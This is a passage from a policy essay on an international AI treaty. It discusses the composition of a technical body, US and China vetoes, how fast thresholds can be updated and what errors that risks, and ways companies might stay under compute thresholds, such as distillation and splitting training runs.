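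Strict rules would shrink the pool of candidates, since AI companies employ many of the people who best understand frontier models and pay them very well. A core of about 25 members, the size of the OPCW's board, would be easier to fill than the UN Panel's 40. Some seats should still go to countries without a large AI industry. Their scientists may know less about training frontier models, but an attack or accident would affect those countries too, and they are unlikely to accept a threshold set only by American and Chinese experts.

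### Would the United States and China accept it?

The United States voted against the list of members for a UN panel that has no powers, so it is very unlikely to let a majority of other countries set limits for its companies. China has shown no sign that it would accept such limits either.

The ozone treaty's double majority stops either of two groups of countries from outvoting the other. An AI treaty could likewise require a majority of the countries that build frontier models and a majority of the rest. This would give the United States and China a veto each, because they build nearly all of these models and a majority of a two-member group requires both.

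Scher and colleagues accept this. Their draft makes the two countries the only initial members of the executive council, which decides by consensus. Either country can also veto the technical body's decisions. They argue that no agreement could work without both countries and that having few decision-makers makes changes quicker. They also concede that neither government is worried enough to sign.

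The 30-day rule would give the technical body some influence despite the vetoes. A government that wanted to cancel an emergency change would have to reject its own experts' warning while the warning was still news. But a company could wait a month before starting a training run. The official who issues the change would also depend on the same two governments for a second term, and so might be reluctant to use the power.

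Other countries could act without either of them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which an international organisation would certify countries that meet safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. If the certified countries made up a large enough market, staying uncertified could be expensive. However, the restrictions would have little effect on a model that a company uses only for its own research, which may be its most capable.

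Giving two governments a veto would be an improvement on the biological weapons talks, where any of 189 parties can block a decision. But the treaty could move only as fast as the more reluctant of the two allowed, however good the science was.

### Speed and mistakes

A body that reports every three months will sometimes be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how easily opinions can swing. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By 5 March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The November figure from Kinniment and colleagues was close to her original forecast, though METR had changed its tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. A body that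 had tightened a rule in March because of one new model might have had to justify that decision by the end of the year.

Slow review doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The IPCC's glacier error passed a long review and then went uncorrected for nearly three years. An AI body could correct a mistake in its next update. Having emergency changes expire unless governments choose to keep them would also limit the damage from a bad one.

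Defenders of speed add that setting a threshold too high is worse than setting it too low, because a high threshold could let a dangerous model through, while a low one makes a company run unnecessary tests. This is a good argument for testing but a poor one for bans, since stopping a useful model for months can do a lot of harm and the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction. Governments that have acted on two false alarms will also be slow to act on a third warning. Stricter rules should therefore require stronger evidence. One credible result could be enough to require more tests, but an order to withhold a model should normally wait until a second laboratory has confirmed the finding.

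### Getting round a threshold

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to stay under a computing threshold. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation), add abilities to an existing model through further training, or split a training run between places that report separately. It adds that no existing rule has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

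Scher and colleagues try to close these gaps. Their draft counts many kinds of training, sets a lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models, and forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the draft's ban on training above 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach 10^22, the point where the draft requires approval and monitoring. The chip limit is therefore a strong barrier to breaking the ban, but a much weaker one to training without approval.

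More efficient training would slowly weaken the ban too. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, inspectors would have to monitor groups of chips a third as large as the year before to keep the same control. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, using interviews and whistleblower protections to check that researchers comply. Governments and scientists would find this much harder to accept than a limit on computing, and the technical body would have to police some of the researchers it most needs as advisers.
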